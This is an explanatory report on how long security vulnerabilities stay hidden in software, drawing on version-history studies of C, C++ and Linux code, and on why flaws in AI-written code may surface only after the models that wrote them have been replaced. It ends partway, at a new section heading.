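# Latent vulnerabilities in AI-written code and the long lifetime of software bugs

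## What a latent vulnerability is and why the delay before its discovery matters

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could exploit to cause harm, for instance by reading other people's records or taking over a machine. It is latent until someone reports or fixes it. Large software projects have always had latent vulnerabilities, and people have typically taken years to find them. AI models now write most of the new code at some large technology companies, and they make mistakes too. This report is about accidental mistakes, not deliberate sabotage by a model.

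Most vulnerabilities look like ordinary working code. The Python function below finds a customer's orders in a database, and a short test checks it.

```python
def find_orders(db, customer):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + customer + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()

def test_find_orders(db):
    assert len(find_orders(db, "alice")) == 2
    assert find_orders(db, "nobody") == []
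```

The test passes. The trouble is that the function pastes whatever a visitor typed into a command in SQL, the language in which programs query databases. A visitor who types `alice` gets Alice's orders. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` gets everyone's: the first quotation mark closes the name early, and the rest becomes part of the command, which now asks for every row where the customer is blank or where 1 equals 1. The repair takes one line. The programmer puts a placeholder in the command and hands the name over separately, so that the database treats it as a plain value whatever characters it contains. The repaired function passes exactly the same test, so the test is no help in choosing between them. (A customer called O'Brien would have crashed the flawed version. With luckier test data, somebody might have noticed.)

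Tests of this sort, called functional tests, check that a program does what its author wanted on inputs the author thought of. Security also depends on every other input, including those chosen by attackers, so researchers who measure the security of AI-written code need separate tests. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, first ran functional tests on AI-written web applications and then attacked them with ready-made exploits, checking for effects such as leaked records. A successful attack proves that the vulnerability exists, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a different attack might have worked.

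The same thing happens in languages such as C, where the programmer has to check that data fits into the memory set aside for it. Without this bounds check, the program still handles every message of normal length correctly. But an overlong message overwrites adjacent memory, which an attacker can sometimes use to take control.

Security specialists sort such weaknesses into numbered classes in a standard list, the CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration). SQL injection, the flaw in `find_orders`, is CWE-89. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, each about a particular flaw in a particular product. If `find_orders` were part of a widely used shop system and someone reported the flaw, it might get a CVE that listed CWE-89 as its class. Studies usually count each CVE as one vulnerability, which is only roughly right. *How Long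 Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of CVE-2019-10207, a single entry for missing checks in the Linux kernel's Bluetooth drivers. Five separate changes introduced the problem over eight years.

Researchers can date those changes because programmers keep code in a version control system such as git, which stores a project's history as a series of commits. A commit is one recorded change, with its date and author. The introducing commit added a flaw to the code, and the fixing commit removed it. In many projects, changes first arrive as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that maintainers review and then merge or reject.

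Review and automatic tools can catch what the tests missed. Static analysis inspects source code for suspicious patterns without running it. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. Static analysis would very probably flag `find_orders`, since pasting text into an SQL command is one of the best-known bad patterns. The flaws that last are presumably less obvious, for example because the dangerous input passes through several files before it reaches the line where it does harm.

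### Five dates in the life of a vulnerability

Alexopoulos and colleagues set out a simple version of a vulnerability's life, building on the security expert Bruce Schneier's idea of a "window of exposure". It has five dates:

1. Introduction: someone commits the flawed code.
2. Discovery: at least one person finds the flaw.
3. Disclosure: the public learns of it.
4. Fix: the project publishes a repair.
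5. Patching: the last affected machine receives the repair.

Real cases often depart from this order. If a researcher reports a flaw to the vendor privately, the vendor can announce the flaw and the repair on the same day, and many projects work this way. Some vendors repair a flaw without ever disclosing it. Attackers who find a flaw first have good reason to keep it secret, so they may be the only ones who know when it was discovered.

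For the question of how long flaws stay hidden, the interesting stretch is the one from introduction to discovery. Unfortunately it is also hard to observe, because nothing in a version history marks the day on which somebody first understood that a line of code was dangerous. What the history does contain is commits. Researchers therefore measure code lifetime, the time between a flaw's introducing commit and its fixing commit, which is the time to discovery plus however long the repair took:

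code lifetime = (discovery − introduction) + (fix − discovery)

Code lifetime is a good estimate of how long a flaw stayed undiscovered if the flaw is years old and the project repaired it within weeks of learning about it. It overstates that time if a report went unanswered for a year or an attacker had been using the flaw in secret.

A flaw can leave the code without anyone having discovered it, and then return. CVE-2017-18174, a flaw that made the Linux kernel release the same piece of memory twice, entered the code in 2015. About a year later a programmer removed it while tidying up the code, and nobody marked the change as a security matter. Six months after that, a commit with new features brought it back, and within another month somebody fixed it for good. Alexopoulos and colleagues always count a flaw's lifetime from the earliest introducing commit to the last fixing commit. They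 use the date of the commit, although the project may merge it later. The delay between the two dates averages about 20 days, which is negligible next to an average lifetime of around four years.

A more awkward limitation is that code lifetime can be measured only for flaws that somebody has fixed. A vulnerability that is still latent has an introducing commit but no fixing commit, so the average leaves it out. Statisticians call this right-censoring, which means that the study ends before the event being measured has happened. It distorts results most when the observation period (how long a study follows code after it is written or merged) is short, as it almost has to be for code that AI models wrote in the past year or two.

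### How coding agents work and what they learn from

A coding agent is an AI model that reads a code base, edits files and runs tests by itself to complete a task. The model is a large language model, a program trained to continue text. Software around it provides tools for reading and editing files and usually for running arbitrary commands. Sun and colleagues describe how the output of each tool is added to the text the model works from. Asked to add an order search to a web shop, an agent might list the files, open the module that handles customers, write `find_orders` in the style of the surrounding code and run the tests. If it gets an error message, it edits the function and tries again. It stops when the tests pass, quite possibly before any human has looked at its work.

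Developers train such models in two broad stages. The exact recipes are mostly company secrets, but the outline is no mystery.

The model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, including a great deal of existing code. Some of that code uses placeholders in its SQL commands and some pastes text together, mostly with no label to mark which is which. The model learns what programmers usually write, so where they are usually careless, there is no particular reason to expect its code to be safer. Latent vulnerabilities in the collection are especially hard to deal with because, by definition, nobody could have labelled them.

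The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a programming task many times, a computer scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that the kinds of steps that led to high scores become more likely. A typical task has much the same form as those in SWE-bench, a well-known test of AI coding ability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that in SWE-bench, a model receives a real open-source code base and a real bug report, and has to write a change that fixes the problem and passes the project's own tests. SWE-bench is for testing models rather than training them, but tasks like these are convenient for both because a computer can run the tests within minutes and produce a clear result, as many times as needed, without human involvement.

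A little notation from Sun and colleagues shows what this kind of scoring leaves out. For a piece of code *y*, let pass(*y*) be 1 if the code does what the task requires and 0 if it does not. Let sec(*y*) be 0 if an attack reveals a vulnerability of the class under test and 1 otherwise. Now suppose that the reward in training is simply pass(*y*), with functional tests deciding:

| Version of `find_orders` | pass | sec | pass × sec |
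|---|---|---|---|
| Pastes the name into the command | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses a placeholder | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both versions earn the full reward, so nothing in this stage of training steers the model away from the dangerous one. If the vulnerable version is shorter or more familiar from the first stage, the model may well keep writing it. The product in the last column does differ between the two versions. Sun and colleagues use such a product to evaluate finished agents, and a developer could in principle use it as a reward if someone has already written the attack.

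Training feedback is any signal about the quality of a model's code that developers use to train that model or its successor. A test result provides this feedback in minutes. A CVE could also serve as training feedback, but it arrives only after someone has found and disclosed the flaw, and someone must then work out that an AI model wrote the code.

### How much new code AI writes

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code. The share had been 25% in 2024 and 50% in the fall of 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Pichai described this code as "AI-generated & approved by engineers", as quoted by Kanchwala (2026) in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, but the figure doesn't show how closely the engineers read the code.

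The change has been even steeper at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged. By May 2026, Anthropic put the share at more than 80%. For September 2026, it was over 90% of code contributions, according to the stock-market filing quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

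The amount of code has grown along with the share. Anthropic estimated that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The filing gives a factor of more than 45 for the third quarter. The two numbers probably measure different things, since output per person is unlikely to have risen more than fivefold in three months. The first describes the typical engineer, while the second is an average, which a few people running many agents at once could raise considerably. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality, but quantity matters when counting latent vulnerabilities. If the number of flaws per thousand lines stays the same, eight times as much code contains eight times as many flaws.

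These companies sell AI and are reporting on their own use of it, so their accounts may not reflect practice at a bank or a hospital. Still, the practice has spread well beyond them. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of over 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents daily at work. They also say that developers review the agents' changes less and less.

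AI now does some of the reviewing as well. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. When Anthropic went back over past incidents on its claude.ai website, it found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. That is useful, since human engineers had let all of those bugs through, but about two thirds would still have reached users. Those bugs were discovered because they caused incidents, whereas a latent vulnerability may cause no visible trouble until someone attacks it.

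### The argument for worrying about the delay

Put together, these facts suggest an argument, which has three steps:

1. AI models write code that contains vulnerabilities which the tests used in training and before merging do not detect.
2. Vulnerabilities of this kind usually take years to surface.
3. Training can correct only those flaws that are known when the training happens.

If all three hold, the flaws that coding agents leave today will be found too late for training to correct the models that wrote them. Anthropic names Claude Opus 4.5 as its best model in November 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview as its best in April 2026, five months later. If a flaw that Opus 4.5 wrote in its first week lasted four years, as is typical in older software, it would surface in late 2029. At the same pace, Anthropic would have replaced its best model nine times by then. It would have trained all nine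 successors without knowing about the flaw, and any of them might write the same kind.

A human programmer can also go years without learning of a mistake, but a model's bad habit can affect thousands of unrelated projects at once, not just one person's code. Later training doesn't repair code that has already been written, so even if the next model never makes the mistake, somebody still has to find and fix every copy that earlier models left behind.

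The argument's premises rest on different kinds of evidence. Experiments can already measure how often AI-written code is vulnerable. It is less clear what counts as "known" at the time of training, because a developer may understand SQL injection in general but know nothing about the line in `find_orders`. The claim that flaws take years to surface has the longest record of evidence, which comes from software that people wrote and, for the most part, people searched for flaws.

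## Version histories: how long vulnerabilities stayed in human-written software

Researchers measure a code lifetime backwards, starting from the fix. The fix is fairly easy to find, because a programmer who repairs a disclosed vulnerability often writes its CVE number in the commit message. The commit that introduced the vulnerability is much harder to find, because nobody knew at the time that it contained a mistake.

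### From the fix back to the mistake

The usual procedure has three steps.

1. Link each CVE to its fixing commit. Alexopoulos and colleagues searched commit messages for CVE and bug numbers, followed links in the National Vulnerability Database (the US government's annotated version of the CVE list) and borrowed lists that other researchers and Linux distributors had compiled. They still found a fixing commit for only about half of the CVEs in their projects, 5,914 of 11,959.
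2. Trace the changed lines. For each line of a file, the command `git blame` shows the commit that last changed it. Researchers run it on the version just before the fix, for the lines that the fix deleted or altered.
3. Estimate the introduction date from the dates of the blamed commits, and subtract it from the date of the fix.

The last step involves some guesswork. Suppose a programmer wrote the dangerous line of `find_orders`, which pastes the name into the command, in March 2015, and a colleague last edited the line below it in March 2019. A fix in March 2021 replaces both lines, so `git blame` returns two dates. The flaw is six years old, but an automatic procedure can't determine which line was dangerous.

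Li and Paxson, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), always used the most recent date, which gives two years in the example. They meant this as a lower bound, and it can be very low. It dated 6.5% of their CVEs at less than ten days old, and when they checked these by hand, they found that someone had recently changed the same code for other reasons. They also couldn't date fixes that only add lines, which made up 22.8% of the commits, because a new line has no earlier history. This is a problem, since programmers often fix a missing bounds check by simply adding one.

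Alexopoulos and colleagues take an average of all the dates instead, weighted by how often `git blame` points to each commit:

estimated introduction date = (b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + bₙdₙ) / (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)

Here dᵢ is the date of a blamed commit and bᵢ is the number of times it is blamed. In the example, each commit is blamed once, so the estimated date is March 2017 and the estimated lifetime is four years, which is closer to the truth but still two years too short. When a fix only adds code, the blame goes to the existing lines just before and after the addition.

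They then checked both methods against 1,171 CVEs for which the commit that introduced the flaw was already known, mostly from the Ubuntu Linux security team's records. The true average lifetime of these flaws was 1,248 days. Li and Paxson's method underestimated lifetimes by 347 days on average, while the weighted average overestimated them by 117.

On single cases, however, even the better method is hopeless. Its errors had a standard deviation of 933 days, or about two and a half years. Only averages are usable, because the errors go in both directions and mostly cancel out. By the researchers' reckoning, an average over 20 CVEs is good to within about 395 days and an average over 100 to within about 176, so they set 20 as their minimum. (These margins assume that the method has no systematic bias. If it really tends to overshoot by 117 days, a larger sample won't help, though four months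 matters little next to several years.)

Identifying the exact commit that introduced a flaw is harder still. The developers of VCCFinder, an earlier tool, checked a sample of its answers by hand and estimated its accuracy at 96%. Alexopoulos and colleagues got about 40% against the known cases. Using `git blame` to work out who wrote a particular flaw, or whether an AI model did, is therefore likely to produce many wrong answers.

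### Eleven C and C++ projects

Alexopoulos and colleagues applied the method to 11 large open-source projects, all written mainly in C or C++. It produced lifetimes for 5,436 of the 5,914 CVEs with a known fix. They excluded the rest for reasons such as having a fix outside the C and C++ files. The mean lifetime was 1,501 days, a little over four years, and the median was 1,078 days, just under three years.

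| Project | What it is | Mean (days) | Median (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | Browser, the basis of Google Chrome | 758 | 585 |
| FFmpeg | Audio and video tools | 1,092 | 846 |
| Firefox | Browser | 1,339 | 1,082 |
| Linux | Operating system kernel | 1,733 | 1,364 |
| QEMU | Machine emulator | 1,744 | 1,554 |
| Wireshark | Network analyser | 1,834 | 1,475 |
| Apache httpd | Web server | 1,900 | 1,576 |
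| PostgreSQL | Database | 2,337 | 2,140 |
| OpenSSL | Encryption library | 2,602 | 2,509 |
| PHP | Programming language | 2,872 | 2,676 |
| Tcpdump | Network analyser | 3,169 | 3,236 |

Linux and the two browsers supplied more than three quarters of the CVEs, and their vulnerabilities have some of the shorter lifetimes. If every project counts equally, the mean lifetime rises to 1,943 days.

Vulnerability lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, with many short values and a long tail. A tenth of the flaws lasted less than 188 days, and a tenth lasted more than 3,520 days, or almost ten years. If the distribution also applies to individual flaws, one that has survived for five years is as likely to be removed in the next month as one introduced yesterday. The curve fits well up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98% of the data, so it is convenient for projections.

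The average lifetime also rose by about 43 days per year, counting each vulnerability in the year it was fixed. The trend was clear in Chromium, Linux and Apache httpd, weaker in four other projects and absent in the remaining four, including Firefox.

Alexopoulos and colleagues think the mean lifetime of vulnerabilities more likely grew because the code as a whole got older while new flaws kept arriving at a similar or higher rate. A more optimistic explanation is that programmers now add fewer flaws than they fix, so the people looking for flaws are working through an old stock. Jonathan Corbet, a journalist who covers Linux, reported a similar view from a kernel developer in 2010, when new static analysis tools were turning up ancient vulnerabilities. But Alexopoulos and colleagues point out that this should have changed the shape of the distribution of lifetimes, which stayed exponential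 as the mean grew.

The rise in lifetimes is poor evidence that flaws were taking longer to find. A flaw cannot be older than the project that contains it, so lifetimes in a young project are short whatever its quality, and the possible maximum grows every year. The average age of all code in these projects tracked the lifetimes of the vulnerabilities closely and was always higher. The gap widened in Chromium, which the researchers take as a hint that its oldest code may be maturing, with few flaws left to find.

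### Why other studies give different figures

Four other studies of version histories arrive at medians from eight months to more than five years.

Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues, in *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, traced 3,663 CVEs in 1,096 projects and many programming languages. Half of the flaws lasted at least 511 days, and the mean was 948. They count from the last commit that contributed to the flaw, because they consider the vulnerability complete only then. But 61% of the vulnerabilities had more than one contributing commit, with an average of 1,520 days between the first and the last, so counting from the first would roughly double the mean. Some of that gap is probably spurious, because when they checked a sample by hand, only 68% of the commits their procedure identified had contributed to the flaw. The errors came mainly from fixes that mixed the repair with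 unrelated changes, such as a new user interface.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed the operating system OpenBSD over 22 years and Firefox over nine. The median lifetime was 477 days for OpenBSD's 263 vulnerabilities and 308 days for Firefox's 1,630. As fixes accumulated, the number of known flaws per line of code fell in both programs. But newly added code showed no steady improvement, so experience didn't obviously make the programmers more careful.

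*Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest lifetimes. It studied 6,464 CVEs from after February 2024, when the Linux project began assigning its own CVE numbers and did so much more readily than before. Across six long-term branches, which are older versions of the kernel that still receive fixes, the median time from introduction to fix was 1,976 days, or 5.4 years. By branch, the median ranged from 1,112 days in the newest (version 6.12) to 2,677 days in the oldest (5.4).

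The authors conclude that newer kernels get fixes sooner. But much of the difference may arise because an old branch receives repairs but few new features, so most flaws in it are at least as old as the branch. The overall median also gives extra weight to old flaws, because the authors count a CVE again for every branch and version in which it appears. A flaw from 2010 is probably in all six branches, while one from last year may be only in the newest.

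In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) looked at 125,183 Linux bugs, including those unrelated to security. Kernel developers often add a "Fixes:" line to a commit message, naming the commit that introduced the bug. This avoids having to guess the bug's origin with `git blame`, because someone who understood the bug has identified it, but only about 28% of the commits that mention a fix have such a tag. The mean lifetime was 2.1 years and the median was 0.7. 13.5% of bugs lasted more than five years, and 4.2% lasted more than ten.

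| Study | What it covers | Start of the lifetime | Median (years) | Mean (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Paxson | 3,094 CVEs, 682 projects | Latest blamed commit | 1.2 (median of project medians) | not given |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 5,436 CVEs, 11 C/C++ projects | Weighted average of blamed commits | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Iannone and colleagues | 3,663 CVEs, 1,096 projects | Last contributing commit | 1.4 | 2.6 |
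| Shi and colleagues, OpenBSD | 263 vulnerabilities | First release after the latest blamed commit | 1.3 | not given |
| Shi and colleagues, Firefox | 1,630 vulnerabilities | First release after the latest blamed commit | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Przymus and colleagues | 6,464 Linux CVEs, counted per branch and version | Estimated introducing commit | 5.4 | not given |
| Qu | 125,183 Linux bugs | Commit named by the fixer | 0.7 | 2.1 |

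Estimates of how long vulnerabilities stayed in Firefox depend heavily on the method. Alexopoulos and colleagues get a median of 1,082 days, while Shi and colleagues get 308 for largely the same years. Like Li and Paxson, Shi and colleagues use the most recent blamed change, but they count from the first release that contains it. They also date all code older than Firefox 4.0 to that version's release in March 2011, so a flaw introduced in 2005 and fixed in 2012 gets a lifetime of about one year.

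When they also tried using the earliest blamed change, the estimated lifetimes of 306 Firefox vulnerabilities went from under a year to over a year. In one of their OpenBSD cases, the fix deleted a 64-line function in which 63 lines dated from 2017 and one was 17 releases older. OpenBSD has a release every six months, so the two possible introduction dates are more than eight years apart.

The Linux studies differ mainly in whether they measured bugs or CVEs. Qu's mean of 2.1 years is less than half the 4.7 years that Alexopoulos and colleagues found for Linux CVEs. Only 158 of Qu's bugs had a CVE number. Many of the others were probably noticed within weeks, before the code was in any finished release, and such errors rarely get a CVE. Only 22% of the records included a request to copy the fix into the stable versions that people run. Qu's median therefore mostly reflects how fast kernel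 developers fix their own errors (30% of the bugs were fixed by whoever had introduced them). The CVE studies cover the bugs that remained after these early fixes.

Qu's mean is also low because the kernel's git history begins in April 2005, when Linus Torvalds moved the code to git without importing its past. In 2007 the longest measurable lifetime was therefore about two years, and the full data set includes all those early years. When Qu looked only at fixes from 2025, the mean was 2.8 years and the median 1.0. Qu considers that smaller sample biased because it contains a backlog of ancient bugs, but developers really are fixing those bugs, so the 2025 figures are arguably a better guide to the age of the bugs they are finding now. The oldest bug in the data, a buffer overflow with a lifetime of 20.7 years, goes back to the start of the git record and may well be older. A cut-off at the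 recent end likewise distorts Qu's breakdown by year of introduction.

The choice of projects also affects the measured lifetimes. In one study, the mean lifetimes for Chromium and Tcpdump differ by a factor of four. The studies by Li and Paxson and by Iannone and colleagues include hundreds of small projects, many of them web applications, where flaws seem to surface sooner.

For vulnerabilities in large C and C++ programs, three to four years is the best estimate, because it comes from the only method that was tested against a large set of known cases. For errors in general, including those that never reach a user, Qu's median of well under a year is more relevant. Most errors by kernel developers are found in less than four years, so it would be a mistake to assume that a typical error by a coding agent will stay hidden that long.

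Severe flaws don't seem to surface any sooner than mild ones. Li and Paxson found practically no correlation between a vulnerability's severity score and its lifetime (−0.06, where 0 means none). Przymus and colleagues also found no overall association in their Linux data, where the median lifetime was 2,115 days for flaws scored "critical" and 1,562 for those scored "low". That makes sense if most of a flaw's lifetime passes before anyone knows it exists, since developers can't prioritize fixing a flaw they don't know about.

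*Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It measures a different interval, from the earliest trace of a flaw in a project's GitHub records, such as a bug report or a commit, to its public disclosure. That interval exceeded a year for 3,228 of 20,951 CVEs. In a sample of 94 of these slow cases, the median time to a patch was only nine days, but the median time to disclosure was 619 days. CVE-2021-3538, for example, was patched in October 2018 but not disclosed until June 2021.

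Nine days is negligible next to a lifetime of several years, so code lifetime is a reasonable estimate of the time to discovery. But it can badly understate how long it takes people outside the project to learn of a flaw. In such cases, an AI developer that relied on CVEs to learn which flaws its models leave behind would find out a year or two after the project had fixed them.

### Do race conditions hide longest?

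A race condition is an error that appears only when two things happen in an unlucky order, for example when one part of a program deletes a record after another part has checked that the record exists but before that part uses it. Such errors are notoriously hard to reproduce, which fits Qu's finding that they lasted 5.1 years on average, longer than any other type. Integer overflows, where a number grows too large for the space that holds it, came next at 3.9 years. Attempts to use an empty pointer, which tend to crash the program at once, lasted 2.2 years.

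Alexopoulos and colleagues found no such pattern. When they pooled all 11 projects, types of flaw differed significantly in how long they took to surface, but the difference disappeared within each of the three largest projects. This is Simpson's paradox. If a type of flaw is common in projects where all flaws take long to surface, it looks slow in the pooled data even though it is no slower than the other flaws in those projects. They concluded that the order of discovery within a project is essentially random.

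Li and Paxson had reported large differences in lifetime between vulnerability types, from a median of 230 days for SQL injection to 573 for race conditions and 781 for buffer overflows. They say that balancing the data across projects didn't change this. However, most of their 682 projects had only one CVE, so types can't be compared within those projects, and SQL injection occurs in a different sort of program from buffer overflows. So it isn't clear whether a flaw like the one in `find_orders` surfaces quickly because of its type or because of the sort of program it's in.

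The two studies nearly agree on how long race conditions lasted in Linux, but they differ on other types of bug. Alexopoulos and colleagues have a category for concurrency errors, by which they mainly mean race conditions. In Linux it has the longest mean lifetime of their six categories, at 1,905 days, or 5.2 years, which is almost exactly Qu's figure. Memory errors in Linux lasted 4.8 years in the CVE data, whereas most of Qu's memory-related types lasted between two and a little over three years.

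Selection could explain this. Most memory errors may crash something quickly, so that developers fix them before release and they never get a CVE. The memory errors that do get a CVE would then be the minority that are hard to find, and they would last about as long as race conditions, few of which are easy to find. Both results would then be correct, because race conditions would be harder to find among all bugs but not noticeably harder among bugs that escaped the early checks.

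Sample size probably also plays a part. Alexopoulos and colleagues divided at most 1,473 Linux CVEs among six categories, and the differences they saw could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.525). Qu had 1,188 race conditions alone, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly three years. The weak point of Qu's result is the labelling. A program assigned the types by searching commit messages for keywords, and some of the "races" are theoretical ones that nobody ever triggered. Fixing a possible race in very old code adds a long lifetime to the average, even if the bug was of little importance.

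Race conditions in the Linux kernel probably go undetected longer than other bugs, but there is no good reason to assume the same of other software. In Chromium, concurrency errors had the shortest mean lifetime of all categories.

### A fix that caused a 19-year bug

Qu describes in detail one long-lived bug in netfilter, the part of the Linux kernel that filters network traffic, for instance for firewalls. Netfilter keeps a table of open connections, and a program can ask for a listing of it.

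The kernel sends the listing in batches. When a batch is full, the kernel bookmarks the entry that didn't fit, so that the next batch can start there. It also has to make sure that the entry still exists by then. Each entry has a reference count, which is the number of places in the kernel that are currently using it, and the kernel frees the entry's memory only when the count falls to zero. So the kernel raises the count by one when it sets the bookmark and lowers it again when it has finished with the bookmark. With the names changed and the details left out, the correct code looks like this:

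```c
if (!fits(batch, entry)) {
    if (entry != bookmark)    /* this check was missing */
        entry->count++;
    bookmark = entry;
    break;
}
```

The check in the second line was missing from August 2006 to August 2025. Suppose an entry's count is 1 because the table is using it. The entry doesn't fit into a batch, so the count goes up to 2. Usually it fits into the next batch and nothing goes wrong. But if it fails to fit a second time, the count goes up to 3, although there is still only one bookmark. Later the kernel lowers the count once for the bookmark and once when the connection closes. That leaves the count at 1, so the kernel never frees the entry.

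One lost entry does little harm until the kernel has to shut down a whole network environment, such as one belonging to a container (an isolated compartment in which servers run programs). Because the kernel waits for every count to reach zero, the shutdown never finishes.

The commit that introduced the bug was meant to fix a deadlock, in which parts of a program block each other indefinitely. Patrick McHardy, a netfilter developer, removed a call that lowered the reference count, which fixed the deadlock but caused the leak.

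Nobody triggered the leak for 19 years, mostly because the same entry has to fail twice in a row, and a new batch normally has room for at least one entry. Florian Westphal, who fixed the bug, wrote that he could reproduce it by running a particular test script in a loop, which took about 20 minutes. An ordinary test that requests a listing once and checks the result would pass. A machine that did hit the bug would show no error at the time, but would hang much later, with nothing to connect the hang to the listing. Qu adds that the code was old and apparently worked, so few developers had reason to reread it.

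A suspicious reviewer might have caught the bug when it was committed in 2006. Qu trained an AI model to estimate how risky a commit is, and it gave this one a 72% risk, partly because the change removed a call that lowers a reference count but kept one that raises it. The result is less impressive because the model's training data covered commits up to 2023, a period that includes the 2006 commit.

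Repairs that cause new problems are common. Iannone and colleagues found that 37% of the commits that contributed to vulnerabilities were bug fixes, judging by their commit messages. Li and Paxson found that 7% of security fixes did not completely fix the vulnerability and nearly 5% harmed the software in some other way. Coding agents train on repairs of this kind, and McHardy's commit would presumably have received the full score in that training.

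### What fuzzing did to lifetimes

If old flaws remain because nobody happens to produce the input that triggers them, fuzzing should reduce how long they last. Developers have fuzzed the Linux kernel on a large scale since about 2016, mainly with a tool called syzkaller.

Alexopoulos and colleagues expected fuzzing to raise the average lifetime of vulnerabilities at first, as fuzzers found very old flaws. The average should then fall well below its old level, because the old flaws would be gone and fuzzers would catch new ones soon after they appeared. They expected to see this mainly in memory errors, the traditional target of fuzzing, so they compared Linux's memory-related CVEs with all its other CVEs from 2011 to 2020. Both groups followed the same trend, and neither showed the expected rise and fall.

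One explanation is that fuzzing a large program is never finished. Four of the five longest-lived flaws among the known cases were memory errors in Linux, each around 5,000 days old. Syzkaller found two of them in USB drivers. Andrey Konovalov had already fuzzed the kernel's USB code and reported a batch of vulnerabilities in 2017. He resumed in 2019 and reported another batch, and a different team then found more with a new technique. Each improvement reached code that earlier tools had missed, so the initial phase of finding old flaws may have lasted for years.

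Qu's data contain some signs that testing shortens the lifetime of bugs. Bugs lasted an average of 1.1 years in BPF, a facility for running small programs inside the kernel, and 1.4 years in graphics drivers. Qu attributes these short lifetimes to dedicated fuzzing. Bugs lasted an average of 4.2 years in drivers for CAN bus, a network used in cars, and 4.0 years in SCTP, a little-used network protocol. Qu suspects that both get less testing. But modern BPF dates only from about 2014, so its bugs have had less time to grow old, and the comparison can't separate the effect of fuzzing from the effect of the code's age.

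The CVE data also leave out many of the bugs that fuzzers find. By the time of the study, developers had fixed more than 3,000 Linux bugs found by syzkaller, about twice the number of Linux CVEs for which the study had a fixing commit. Most of the 3,000 never got a CVE, in some cases because the fix came before the next release. Alexopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why they saw no effect from fuzzing. If a fuzzer catches a flaw within two weeks, the flaw never enters the CVE record, so it can't bring down the average lifetime.

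## Calculations: what a short observation period can show about young code

Linux kernel developers seem to have become much faster at finding bugs. Qu sorted the kernel bugs by the year in which they entered the code:

| Year of introduction | Bugs | Mean lifetime (years) | Found within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,033 | 9.9 | 0% |
| 2014 | 3,991 | 3.9 | 31% |
| 2018 | 11,334 | 1.7 | 54% |
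| 2022 | 11,090 | 0.8 | 69% |

Most of the apparent twentyfold drop in bug lifetimes, to about five months for bugs from 2024, is probably due to the shorter time those bugs have been observed than bugs from 2010. Estimates for AI-written code are especially prone to the same error because nearly all of that code is younger than the youngest bugs in the table.

### Young bugs can't have long lifetimes

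Qu points out that the data, collected in January 2026, are right-censored, which means they leave out the lifetimes of bugs that had not yet been fixed. A bug from the middle of 2022 could have a recorded lifetime of three and a half years at most. If it lasts for ten years, it won't enter the data or affect the average until 2032. Bugs from 2010, by contrast, had had more than 15 years to surface.

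Qu considers the last column a fairer comparison, since every bug from 2022 has had a full year to be found, and reads the rise from 0% to 69% as real progress. But the 69% is too high as well, because it is a share of the 2022 bugs fixed by January 2026 rather than of all the bugs from 2022. Nobody knows how many are still latent, but if there are another 5,000, the true figure is 48%.

How much of the trend could this produce on its own? Suppose that nothing ever improved, and that bugs from every year surfaced at the same constant rate, with an average lifetime of 1,501 days (the mean that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured for CVEs in 11 C and C++ projects). Applied in January 2026, Qu's method would then have given these results:

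| Year of introduction | Apparent mean lifetime (years) | Apparent share found within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3.7 | 22% |
| 2014 | 3.4 | 23% |
| 2018 | 2.7 | 26% |
| 2022 | 1.5 | 38% |

The true values would be 4.1 years and just under 22% in every row. So a process that never changed would still seem to get much faster, though by less than in Qu's table.

Epidemiologists have the same problem early in an outbreak, when people with long incubation periods have not fallen ill yet. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) give an example from early 2020 in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*. The average incubation period of COVID-19 was estimated at 3.49 days without correcting for these missing cases and 4.69 days after correcting for them. The correction lengthened the quarantine needed to cover 99% of cases from 10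 days to 14.

Charniga and colleagues call this problem right truncation, which means that a case is missing from the data until the event happens. It differs from right-censoring in the strict sense, where researchers know about a case but stop watching before the event happens.

Strict right-censoring has a standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimator. At each age *t*, it multiplies the share of cases still open by 1 − *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number that close at that age and *n* is the number still open and under observation just before. Cases still open at the end of the study therefore count in *n* for as long as they were observed. Przymus and colleagues used this method for Linux CVEs, which lets them include a known flaw that some kernel branch has not fixed yet. The method can't include a flaw that nobody knows about, because nobody can count it in *n*.

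### Why no bug from 2010 surfaced within a year

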